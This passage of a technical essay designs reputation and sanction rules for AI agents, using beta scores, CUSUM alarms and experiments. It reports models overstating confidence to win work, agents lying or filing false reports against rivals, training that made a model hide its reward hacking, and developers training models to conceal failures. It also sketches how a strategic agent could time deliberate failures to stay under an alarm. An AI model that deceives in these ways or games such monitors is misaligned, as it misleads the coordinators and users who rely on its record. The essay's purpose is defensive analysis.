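The model was more cautious than the theory's ideal agent. In conditions where the ideal agent would lie on every hard task, the model lied on about 72% of them. It also showed the jump at w = 0.46 when its reputation would have survived a failure, a case where the theory predicts no jump. When Arghal and colleagues asked the model what payoff it expected from each report, it chose the report with the higher expected payoff 95% of the time, but its estimates were too pessimistic. It estimated a 68% chance that the user would accept a confident report when acceptance was certain, and it expected less than half of the next fee when that fee was guaranteed.

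This is clearer evidence of strategic behaviour than anything Yang and colleagues' merchants did without a note, and it came from a model that had no training in the game. The difference may come from how each model learned about its incentives. The merchants had to infer from falling sales that their lies were costing them money. The agent in the Confidence Game was given a description of its situation, and the questions about expected payoffs may have encouraged it to calculate. The comparison suggests that these models respond more readily to incentives that someone explains to them than to losses they have to interpret.

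It is less clear whether a heavier failure weight would have made the model more honest. The model already acted as if a single failure could lose it the user's trust, so a rule that really had this effect might change little. The penalty could also make a very patient agent too cautious. If every failure cost an agent its next fee, an agent with w below 0.13 would do better to report low confidence even on tasks with an 85% chance of success, because it can't fail at a task it is rejected for.

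### Overconfidence with and without incentives

The ordinary overconfidence discussed in the previous section could come entirely from poor self-knowledge. Arghal and colleagues tested how much incentives add to it by having a model estimate its chances of answering multiple-choice mathematics questions correctly. When asked directly, the model stated an average confidence of 82.2%, which was 9.6 percentage points above its actual accuracy of 72.6%. When its stated confidence determined whether a user would hire it, the gap doubled to 19.2 points.

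Its reports also became less informative. Its average confidence was 0.285 higher on right answers than on wrong ones outside the game, but only 0.139 higher in the game. Of the answers with a stated confidence of at least 0.90, 86.8% were right outside the game and 74.0% were right in it, although the average stated confidence was nearly the same.

About half of the gap in the game was therefore present before the model had any reason to exaggerate. The rest appeared with the game, and some of it could come from the different wording of the prompt rather than from the fee. Incentives are the more likely cause, because the model also overstated its confidence in the version with known chances of success, where it had no uncertainty about its own ability. Miscalibration is therefore not always a lack of self-knowledge.

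If a coordinator fitted one of the corrections described earlier to the model's answers to direct questions, the correction would be too small once the model competes for work. Fitting it to reports from the game would fix their average level, but Shen's proof implies that an order-preserving correction couldn't make the reports better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

Arghal and colleagues calculated how much the model's reporting would reduce users' benefit in the two-task game. A user who treated the reports as honest would lose 68% of the benefit she would get from an honest agent. Of this loss, 71% comes from information missing from the reports, and the rest from believing them too readily. So a user who knew exactly how the agent reports could recover about 20% of the benefit, but no user could recover the other 48% or so. If every agent were strategic, a trusting user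 would be better off doing all the work herself unless more than 64% of agents were of the more capable kind.

### Developers who respond to the score

The developer or operator of a model may be strategic even when the model isn't. If a company tests several versions and releases the one with the best score, its agent changes in response to scores from one release to the next, although no single version reacts to anything. In Yang and colleagues' markets, someone has to decide to put the note about losses into a merchant's prompt, and an owner who is losing sales has a reason to do so.

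A heavier failure weight can strengthen the developer's incentive to improve a good model. Suppose the developer's income is proportional to the long-run score, and it could raise the model's success rate from 90% to 95%. Under a symmetric rule, the score rises by 0.05. With ω = 3, it rises from 0.75 to 0.86, a gain of 0.11, so the same improvement earns the developer more than twice as much. Below a success rate of 63%, the effect reverses. An improvement from 50% to 60% raises a symmetric score by 0.10 but a score with ω = 3 by only 0.08.

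The penalty of a few lost tasks after one failure matters little to a developer that updates its model every few months, unlike an agent deciding whether to cheat on the next task. The developer cares about the model's score over the life of a release, summed over every copy in use.

A developer can raise a model's score by hiding failures as well as by reducing them. Suppose the coordinator's checks initially catch every failure, and the developer can either halve the number of failures or train the model so that half of its failures pass the checks. Either way, the recorded success rate rises from 90% to 95%, and the score rises by the same amount. With ω = 3, concealment and improvement are both rewarded more than they would be under a symmetric rule. Training the model to get a better score can also teach it to conceal failures without the developer intending it, if concealment is easier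 than improvement.

### Training that changed what a model wrote

In a small training run at Google, a model became less open about reward hacking, which means earning reward in training without doing the task as intended. The run was not part of any production model. Google analysed it to estimate what happens when training puts direct pressure on a model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the figures, and *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the passage.

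Over the run, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that suggest reward hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from about 11.2% to about 36.4%. If the number of hacks also grew by 26%, unmentioned hacks became about four times as common, and mentioned hacks fell by only about 10%. Much of the drop in suspicious words may therefore reflect briefer mentions.

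In a comparable run after Google had removed the reasoning from view, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is evidence that the pressure on its reasoning made the model less open. It doesn't show that the pressure caused the 26% rise in hacking, since models can learn to exploit their grading during training without that pressure.

Google's run did not involve a reputation score, but a developer would create the same kind of pressure by training a model to raise its score and grading its written reasoning during training. The effects can persist after training, even if the model's weights are then frozen and it is never given a score again. Such a model counts as a fixed-policy agent, because its behaviour on a given task no longer depends on its current score. But it may have learned to fail in ways that the coordinator's checks miss, in which case its record would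 overstate its success rate.

### How far the evidence reaches

There is a strong case for treating a frozen model as a fixed-policy agent when it works on a cooperative task with a hidden score, such as the code agent fixing a bug. The score isn't part of the model's input, so no experiment is needed to show that the model doesn't respond to it. This holds only between updates, and only if changes in the score don't change the coordinator's instructions or the agent's notes.

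An agent that sees its score on such a task could respond to it, but none of these studies measured whether a model writes better code when it sees that its rating has dropped. A model that is already doing its best may have little room to improve. It has more room to change its choices, such as whether to run an extra test, admit doubt or turn down a hard task. Yang and colleagues and Arghal and colleagues measured changes only in what models claimed, not in how well they could do a job.

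In competition, models were quick to exploit others and slower to react to penalties. In Yang and colleagues' study, models acting as merchants lied when rivals sold similar products. Ye and Steinhardt's fine-tuned agents filed false reports when they benefited from removing a rival. A penalty won't necessarily deter such unreliable agents. Unless they understand what they will lose by failing, the coordinator can expect the penalty to do little more than limit the damage they cause.

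Memory helps if it records the reason for a loss as well as the loss. Yang and colleagues' merchants could keep their own running notes between rounds, but in version C this was not enough. The note that worked gave the likely cause of the loss and stayed visible after the rating had recovered. An agent whose operator or memory system writes such notes could respond to penalties that other copies of the same model ignore. A coordinator therefore can't classify an agent by its underlying model alone.

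None of these experiments measured how a language model's behaviour changes when only the weight of a failure is varied. Arghal and colleagues varied the user's beliefs and the value of the current fee, and Yang and colleagues compared several penalty rules but sent every merchant the note. The evidence that some models respond to their reputation is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they would behave better with ω = 3 than with ω = 1.

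## Choosing a rule when behaviour may change or the agent's kind is unknown

An agent's success rate can drop from 90% to 60% overnight even if the agent isn't acting strategically. Its operator may have installed a new model version, a tool it relies on may have broken, or an attacker may have taken control of it. Weighting failures more heavily makes the score fall faster in all three cases, but it also lowers the scores of agents that haven't changed. A coordinator can avoid penalising those agents by using a separate check for changes in behaviour.

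### Changes that nobody announces

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, monitored 189 hosted models for more than four months. Every hour they sent each model the letter "x" and tracked the probabilities it assigned to the first piece of text in its reply. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per model per year. Of these, 34 affected models with openly published weights, which users might expect to stay the same. None of the providers they contacted confirmed a specific change, although one said it made changes regularly. At this rate, a coordinator using ten hosted models would see eight or nine changes a year. The method doesn't show whether a change made the model better or worse.

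A record kept under one name can therefore cover several different agents. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their models. All nine offer dated version names, but only two publish a central list of which dated version each general name currently refers to. DeepSeek has used the name deepseek-chat since May 2024 while replacing the model behind it several times. Companies can also change the instructions, tools or routing around a model without changing its weights. The documents a model retrieves can change as well (*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models*, 2026).

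When the coordinator knows about an update, it should start a new record, perhaps carrying over a small part of the old one. *RADE* (2026), a framework for running language models safely, recommends testing each update on a fixed set of requests and on a fresh set. The tester counts the requests for which the old and new versions choose different kinds of outcome, such as answering or passing the request to a person, and inspects them. An answer's content can change without affecting this count, so the tester also has to check whether the answers are right.

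### The limits of forgetting

A forgetting factor lets the score follow changes that nobody announced, but it makes the score noisier. Hammer and Yazidi (2019), in *Parameter Estimation in Abruptly Changing Dynamic Environments*, give the variance of a symmetric moving average with forgetting factor λ as

p(1 − p) × (1 − λ) / (1 + λ),

when the success rate p stays constant. The table shows the standard deviation for an agent that succeeds 90% of the time, and how long the average score takes to reach 0.7 if the agent's success rate suddenly drops to 0.6.

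| Forgetting factor | Standard deviation at p = 0.9 | Tasks to reach 0.7 after the drop |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.07 | 11 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 22 |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 110 |

With a factor of 0.9, the score follows the drop quickly, but an unchanged agent will often score 0.83 or 0.97 by chance. With a factor of 0.99, the score is steady, but the coordinator delegates about a hundred more tasks before the score reflects the drop.

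ElSalamouny, Krukow and Sassone (2009), in *An analysis of the exponential decay principle in probabilistic trust models*, point out that discounting the past is wrong if an agent's success rate never changes. In one of their examples, an agent succeeds five times and then fails once. The failure lowers its ordinary beta score from 0.86 to 0.75. With a forgetting factor of 0.5, the score drops from 0.75 to just under 0.5, as if the five successes had given the coordinator almost no information.

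Hammer and Yazidi keep two estimates, a plain average of all outcomes and a moving average that favours recent ones. They use the plain average as long as the two stay close. When the two differ by more than chance would explain, they either set the plain average to the moving average or restart it from the latest outcome. The estimate can then stay steady between changes and adjust quickly when behaviour changes.

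### A cumulative-sum alarm

Engineers have used another method, the cumulative sum or CUSUM, since the 1950s to detect faults in manufacturing. The coordinator chooses the success rate it considers normal, p₀, and a lower rate it wants to detect, p₁. It starts a running total at zero and adds a number to it after each task:

after a failure, ln((1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀))

after a success, ln(p₁ / p₀)

The second number is negative. If the total would drop below zero, the coordinator sets it to zero. If it rises above a chosen threshold, the coordinator raises an alarm.

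A test for a fall in success rate from 0.9 to 0.6 adds ln(0.4/0.1), or 1.39, for each failure and subtracts 0.41 for each success. The alarm threshold is 3. The table shows eight tasks by an agent that succeeded in 90 of its previous 100.

| Task | Outcome | Alarm total | Symmetric beta score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Success | 0 | 0.893 |
| 2 | Success | 0 | 0.894 |
| 3 | Success | 0 | 0.895 |
| 4 | Failure | 1.39 | 0.887 |
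| 5 | Success | 0.98 | 0.888 |
| 6 | Success | 0.58 | 0.889 |
| 7 | Failure | 1.96 | 0.881 |
| 8 | Failure | 3.35 (alarm) | 0.873 |

The alarm goes off after the third failure, when the beta score has fallen by only 0.02. It can respond this quickly because the total resets at zero, so a long good record can't build up credit against later failures.

With a threshold of 3, the alarm takes an average of nine or ten tasks to detect a fall to 0.6. An agent that stays at 0.9 triggers a false alarm about once every 190 tasks. Raising the threshold to 5 spaces false alarms well over 1,000 tasks apart but increases the average detection delay to about 16 tasks.

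### Why failures count for more in the alarm

The alarm counts a failure 3.4 times as much as a success. It weights each outcome by how much that outcome changes the log-odds that the agent's success rate has fallen from 90% to 60%. A failure is four times as likely at the lower rate, and a success is two thirds as likely. The weights depend only on these two rates, so the extra weight on failures isn't a penalty.

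| Fall to detect | Failure adds | Success subtracts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 to 0.90 | 2.30 | 0.10 | 24 |
| 0.90 to 0.60 | 1.39 | 0.41 | 3.4 |
| 0.60 to 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 1 |
| 0.50 to 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.92 | 0.5 |

To detect a fall in the success rate from 0.5 to 0.2, a rule should count a success about twice as much as a failure. A designer who gives failures more weight because they seem more serious would not arrive at this ratio.

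The weights can also account for each task's difficulty. Hubig, Lack and Mansmann (2020), in *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care*, describe a version for hospitals that adjusts for each patient's risk. If a task normally fails with probability f, and the coordinator wants to detect an R-fold rise in the odds of failure, a failure adds ln(R / (1 − f + Rf)) and a success subtracts ln(1 − f + Rf). A fall in the success rate from 0.9 to 0.6 multiplies the odds of failure by 6. With R = 6, a failure on a database migration that normally fails 40% of the time adds only 0.69, and a success subtracts 1.10. This adjustment keeps a run of hard tasks from setting off the alarm by itself.

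### Keeping the alarm apart from the score

The coordinator can run the alarm beside an unbiased score without letting either affect the other. Cordier, Prieur and colleagues (2024) did this for surgeons in Lyon in *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart*. Their chart shows a running count of complications above or below the number expected for each surgeon's patients. A CUSUM runs in the background and colours the stretches in which the surgeon's results became unusually bad or good, without changing the count.

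After an alarm, the coordinator should pause risky work, look for a cause and start a new estimate. The new estimate shouldn't rely on the outcomes that triggered the alarm, because a run of tasks that ends in an alarm contains more failures than usual even when nothing has changed. In the example, the total left zero at task 4, and the agent failed three of the five tasks from there on. A few supervised tasks after the alarm give a fairer estimate.

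Butt (2026), in *Bernoulli CUSUM and Bayes-Optimal Detection Ceilings for Trust Fraud*, uses an alarm to switch on an asymmetric rule. Butt replaced a fifth of the traders in a network of 5,881 who had rated one another on the site Bitcoin-OTC with simulated attackers. Each trader's score is a symmetric moving average until the alarm goes off. After that, a bad rating removes 30% of the score, a good one closes only 5% of the gap to 1, and the published score can't exceed 0.30. The symmetric average alone ranked a random honest trader above a random attacker 71.9% of the time, and the full method raised this to 74.9%. Butt added the alarm, the unequal steps and the cap together, so this result doesn't show how much the unequal steps contributed.

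Under Butt's rule, an alarm never clears. Given enough ratings, an honest trader with a constant success rate will trigger a false alarm, and its score can never again exceed 0.30. A coordinator can avoid this permanent cap by resetting the alarm and re-examining the agent.

### What the alarm misses

The alarm needs a reasonably long record. With the weights above, two failures in a row bring the total to only 2.77, so an agent must fail at least three times to set it off. Half the traders on Bitcoin-OTC had received two ratings or fewer. Between 19% and 59% of Butt's attackers received enough ratings for an alarm, depending on the type of attack. Hubig and colleagues found that most simulated declines in small hospitals, with about seven cases a year, went undetected within the year. They recommend setting the threshold by simulation. The coordinator would simulate many records of the expected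 length for an agent that hasn't changed, note the highest total in each, and set the threshold at a level that only a small share of those totals, such as 5%, exceed.

The coordinator also has to know the agent's normal success rate. If it assumes 90% for an agent that has always succeeded 80% of the time, false alarms come about every 34 tasks instead of every 190. *Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence when the Pre-change Parameter is Unknown* (Ross, Tasoulis and Adams, 2012) describes a method that doesn't need this rate in advance. After each outcome, the method splits the record at every possible point and tests whether the failure rates before and after differ by more than chance would explain. In simulations, it performed about as well as a CUSUM given the true rates before and after the change.

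A strategic agent can also avoid the alarm by failing on purpose once after every four successes. The four successes bring the total back to zero, so it never rises above 1.39. The symmetric score will eventually reflect the agent's 80% success rate. The coordinator therefore needs the alarm to detect sudden changes and the score to detect steady cheating. Butt's simulated attackers followed fixed patterns, and Butt notes that an attacker that monitored its own score would be harder to catch.

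### Measuring how much depends on behaviour

Before adding a penalty, the coordinator can estimate how much it stands to gain from influencing agents and how much from choosing among them. Hazard and Singh's index of signalling and sanctioning measures this. The sanctioning share is

average difference from behaviour / (average difference from choice + average difference from behaviour),

with both averages taken over all parties. The signalling share is the rest.

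In their laptop example, seller A charges $400 and seller B charges $350. The buyer values a refurbished laptop at $500 from A and $490 from B, and an unrefurbished one at $200 from A and $250 from B. Refurbishing costs A $150 and B $80.

| Party | Difference from choice of partner | Difference from behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Seller A | $200 | $150 |
| Seller B | $100 | $80 |
| Buyer | $100 | $270 |
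| Average | $133 | $167 |

Each seller's first figure is the price minus what it paid for the laptop. The seller earns this only if the buyer chooses it. The second figure is the money the seller saves by not refurbishing. Choosing the wrong seller costs the buyer $40 if both refurbish and $100 if neither does, and the index uses the larger figure. Being cheated costs the buyer $300 with A and $240 with B, an average of $270.

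These averages give the sanctioning share of 0.56 mentioned earlier. Hazard and Singh's paper prints it as 0.66, which must be a slip, because the signalling share is 0.44 and the two add up to 1. For the buyer alone, the sanctioning share is 270/370, or 0.73. A coordinator is in the buyer's position, so its own figures may be worth checking as well as the average.

The index measures how much is at stake in the agents' behaviour, not whether a penalty would change it. Suppose a code agent could skip its tests, which would lose the coordinator $50 a task. The index counts the $50 even if the agent would run its tests every time regardless of its score. Hazard and Singh advise leaving out actions that no rational agent would take. The coordinator has to run an experiment to find out whether an agent's behaviour is fixed.

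### Testing whether an agent responds

The coordinator can run an experiment by drawing tasks from one pool and choosing at random what the agent sees with each. In one arm, the agent sees its score, the update rule and the penalty for failure, which the coordinator enforces. In the other, it sees neutral text of the same length, as in Yang and colleagues' experiment with merchants. If the agent keeps notes between tasks, the coordinator should keep each copy of the agent in a single arm, because a copy that has seen its score may remember it.

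The number of tasks needed in each arm, for an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, is about

7.84 × [f₁(1 − f₁) + f₂(1 − f₂)] / (f₁ − f₂)²,

where f₁ and f₂ are the two failure rates. To detect a difference between 10% and 15%, the coordinator needs about 680 tasks in each arm. For 10% and 20% it needs about 200, and for 10% and 12% about 3,800.

The coordinator should check the work in both arms in the same way, and have someone re-examine a sample of the passes in case the penalty leads the agent to hide its failures. It should also count the tasks the agent declines, because an agent can reduce its failures by refusing hard tasks, which the coordinator may or may not want.

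A lower failure rate in the first arm shows that the text or the penalty worked, but not which one. Another arm could ask the agent to check its work carefully. If that reduces failures just as much, the coordinator can put the request in every prompt and leave the score alone. If the agent responds to its score, the coordinator still needs to compare ω = 1 with ω = 3 to find out whether the heavier weight adds anything.

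If the two arms show no difference, several possibilities remain:

- The effect may be too small to detect. If the agent fails 10% of the time in both arms, 680 tasks in each leave a margin of error of about 3 percentage points in either direction.
- The agent may respond when more is at stake than in the test, or when it has more time to learn from its losses.
- The agent's developer may respond to the score by changing the next version.
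- The agent may contain a trigger that the test tasks never set off.
- A strategic agent that knows the purpose of the test may behave the same in both arms to escape the penalty.

A null result therefore applies only to one version of an agent, with its current prompt and memory, on the kind of task the coordinator tested. It is a reason not to rely on deterrence under those conditions, but it doesn't prove that the agent is safe.

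An agent that can read a penalty may still not respond to it. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) describes a simulated society of language-model agents with rules and sanctions. In one of its studies, most sanctioned agents committed another crime, and the median time to the next crime was one hour of game time. The agent that committed most of the crimes could read its sanctions but didn't change its behaviour.

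### Separating estimate, threshold and sanction

These results favour a design in which each part has one purpose. The estimate is a symmetric beta score for each kind of task, corrected for missing or mistaken reports. The CUSUM alarm signals when the coordinator should restart the estimate. In *Reputation Dynamics and Convergence*, Hazard and Singh say that a reputation measure should be accurate whatever the observer first believed, and should settle quickly. The estimate can meet both aims because it serves no other purpose.

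The decision threshold is L/(1 + L), as before, where L is the loss from a failure divided by the gain from a success.

The sanction is a loss that the coordinator imposes separately from the score, such as a fixed number of periods without paid work or a deduction from a deposit. The deterrence condition determines its size. The coordinator uses the sanction only where a test or other evidence shows that the agent's behaviour responds to it. When the sanction ends, the agent returns with a score that still estimates its success rate.

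An estimate of a deterred agent's reliability is valid only while the sanction remains in force. An agent that behaves well because it would lose five periods of work if it misbehaved may succeed 95% of the time, and the coordinator may then decide that the sanction is unnecessary. If the coordinator removes it, the agent's record no longer predicts its behaviour.

A coordinator can also restrict what an agent can do. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) lists measures such as closing communication channels, removing access to shared memory and revoking tools. These limit damage even if the agent doesn't change its behaviour in response, so the coordinator can base them on the estimate and the threshold alone.

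Sometimes the operator responds to a sanction when the agent doesn't. *Guardrails Between Agents* reports a study in which the operator, not the agent, was behind the cheating, and argues that contracts, liability and regulation still work on operators. But *Tempting the Agent* (2026) points out that an operator may be able to replace an agent's identity at little cost, so the coordinator may also need to require a deposit or a verified owner.

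There is little direct evidence on how well a separate sanction works. Johnson's simulations never used the proposed sanctions, partly because the reputation scores reduced the influence of misbehaving agents before the sanctions could apply. Johnson suggests the threat of sanctions might still deter operators who understand the rules, but calls this unverified.

### A mixed population

Suppose a coordinator has 100 agents and can offer each of them one task per period. A success gains it 1 and a failure loses it 4, so the right threshold for an agent's success rate is 0.8. Eighty of the agents have a fixed policy and succeed 90% of the time, which brings an average of 0.5 per task. The other twenty are strategic. They succeed 95% of the time when honest, which brings 0.75 per task, but they profit from cheating and will cheat as often as the rules allow.

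With a symmetric score and no sanction, the strategic agents cheat until their success rate is just above 0.8, and the coordinator gains nothing from them. With ω = 3 and the same cut-off of 0.8, an agent needs a true success rate above 0.923 to pass. The strategic agents then cheat less, and the coordinator gains 0.615 per task from them, but it rejects all eighty fixed-policy agents. Lowering the cut-off to 0.57 would readmit the fixed-policy agents, but it would also let the strategic agents cheat as much as before.

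Suppose the coordinator uses a symmetric score and excludes an agent for five periods after each failure. This is enough to deter the strategic agents in the earlier example with a gain of 3. Honest strategic agents then work 80% of the time and yield an average of 0.6 per period. Under the same sanction, fixed-policy agents work only two thirds of the time and yield 0.33.

| Rule | Per fixed-policy agent | Per strategic agent | Total, 20 strategic agents | Total, 60 strategic agents |
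|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric score, no sanction | 0.50 | 0 | 40.0 | 20.0 |
| Single score, ω = 3 | 0 | 0.62 | 12.3 | 36.9 |
| Symmetric score, sanction for all | 0.33 | 0.60 | 38.7 | 49.3 |
| Symmetric score, sanction for strategic agents only | 0.50 | 0.60 | 52.0 | 56.0 |

Sanctioning everyone is slightly worse than sanctioning no one when twenty agents are strategic, but better when more than about 22% of the agents are. The single score with ω = 3 does better than the symmetric score without a sanction only when more than about 45% are strategic.

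The separate sanction works best if the coordinator can tell strategic agents from fixed-policy ones. Even if it misclassifies a fifth of each kind, the total with twenty strategic agents drops from 52.0 to 46.9, which is still higher than under the other rules. Testing every agent separately would take 136,000 tasks at 680 per arm, so in practice the coordinator would test one group of agents at a time. Agents in a group share the same model, prompt, memory system and operator.

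The result depends on the fixed-policy agents' success rate. If they succeeded 99% of the time, their long-run score with ω = 3 would be 0.97 and the coordinator would keep them all. The single score would then do better than in the table, and with twenty strategic agents it would outperform the symmetric score without a sanction.

### When a single asymmetric score makes sense

A single asymmetric score is a reasonable choice when honest agents almost never fail the check. Suppose the check is whether an agent tried to send a password outside the company, and an honest agent passes 99.9% of the time. Even with ω = 10, its long-run score is 0.99. With the same weight, an agent that succeeds on 90% of its coding tasks would score 0.47. A designer can therefore use a heavy weight for security violations and a symmetric score for the quality of work.

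A weighted score is simpler than the design with separate parts, which needs normal success rates, an alarm threshold, task costs and a length of exclusion. The coordinator can get any of these wrong, and a small coordinator may never have the 1,360 tasks that a sensitivity test requires. A weighted score can also help if other people need a single number that they can understand and audit. The coordinator should publish ω with the score so that readers can recover the success rate.

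The case for weighting failures more heavily than successes is strongest when the adversary is unknown and a mistaken exclusion does little harm. DynaTrust, by Li and colleagues, meets both conditions. It targets sleeper agents that a sensitivity test can't identify, and it replaces any agent it cuts off with a clean replica, so excluding a harmless agent loses little more than that agent's memory. In tests that mixed ordinary programming tasks with malicious instructions, DynaTrust blocked more attacks than AgentShield, an earlier defence, and wrongly flagged fewer harmless tasks. The two systems also differ in how they screen instructions and recover from attacks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the failure weight.

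For the most serious acts, a coordinator could simply remove an agent after one confirmed violation. This would stop an agent with a long good record, whose weighted score might hardly change after the violation, but it requires a very reliable check. If the check wrongly flags 1% of harmless instructions, an honest agent would last only 100 instructions on average. A weighted score with ω = 50 and a cut-off of 0.3 would usually keep that agent, because 1% is well below the 4.5% limit calculated earlier.
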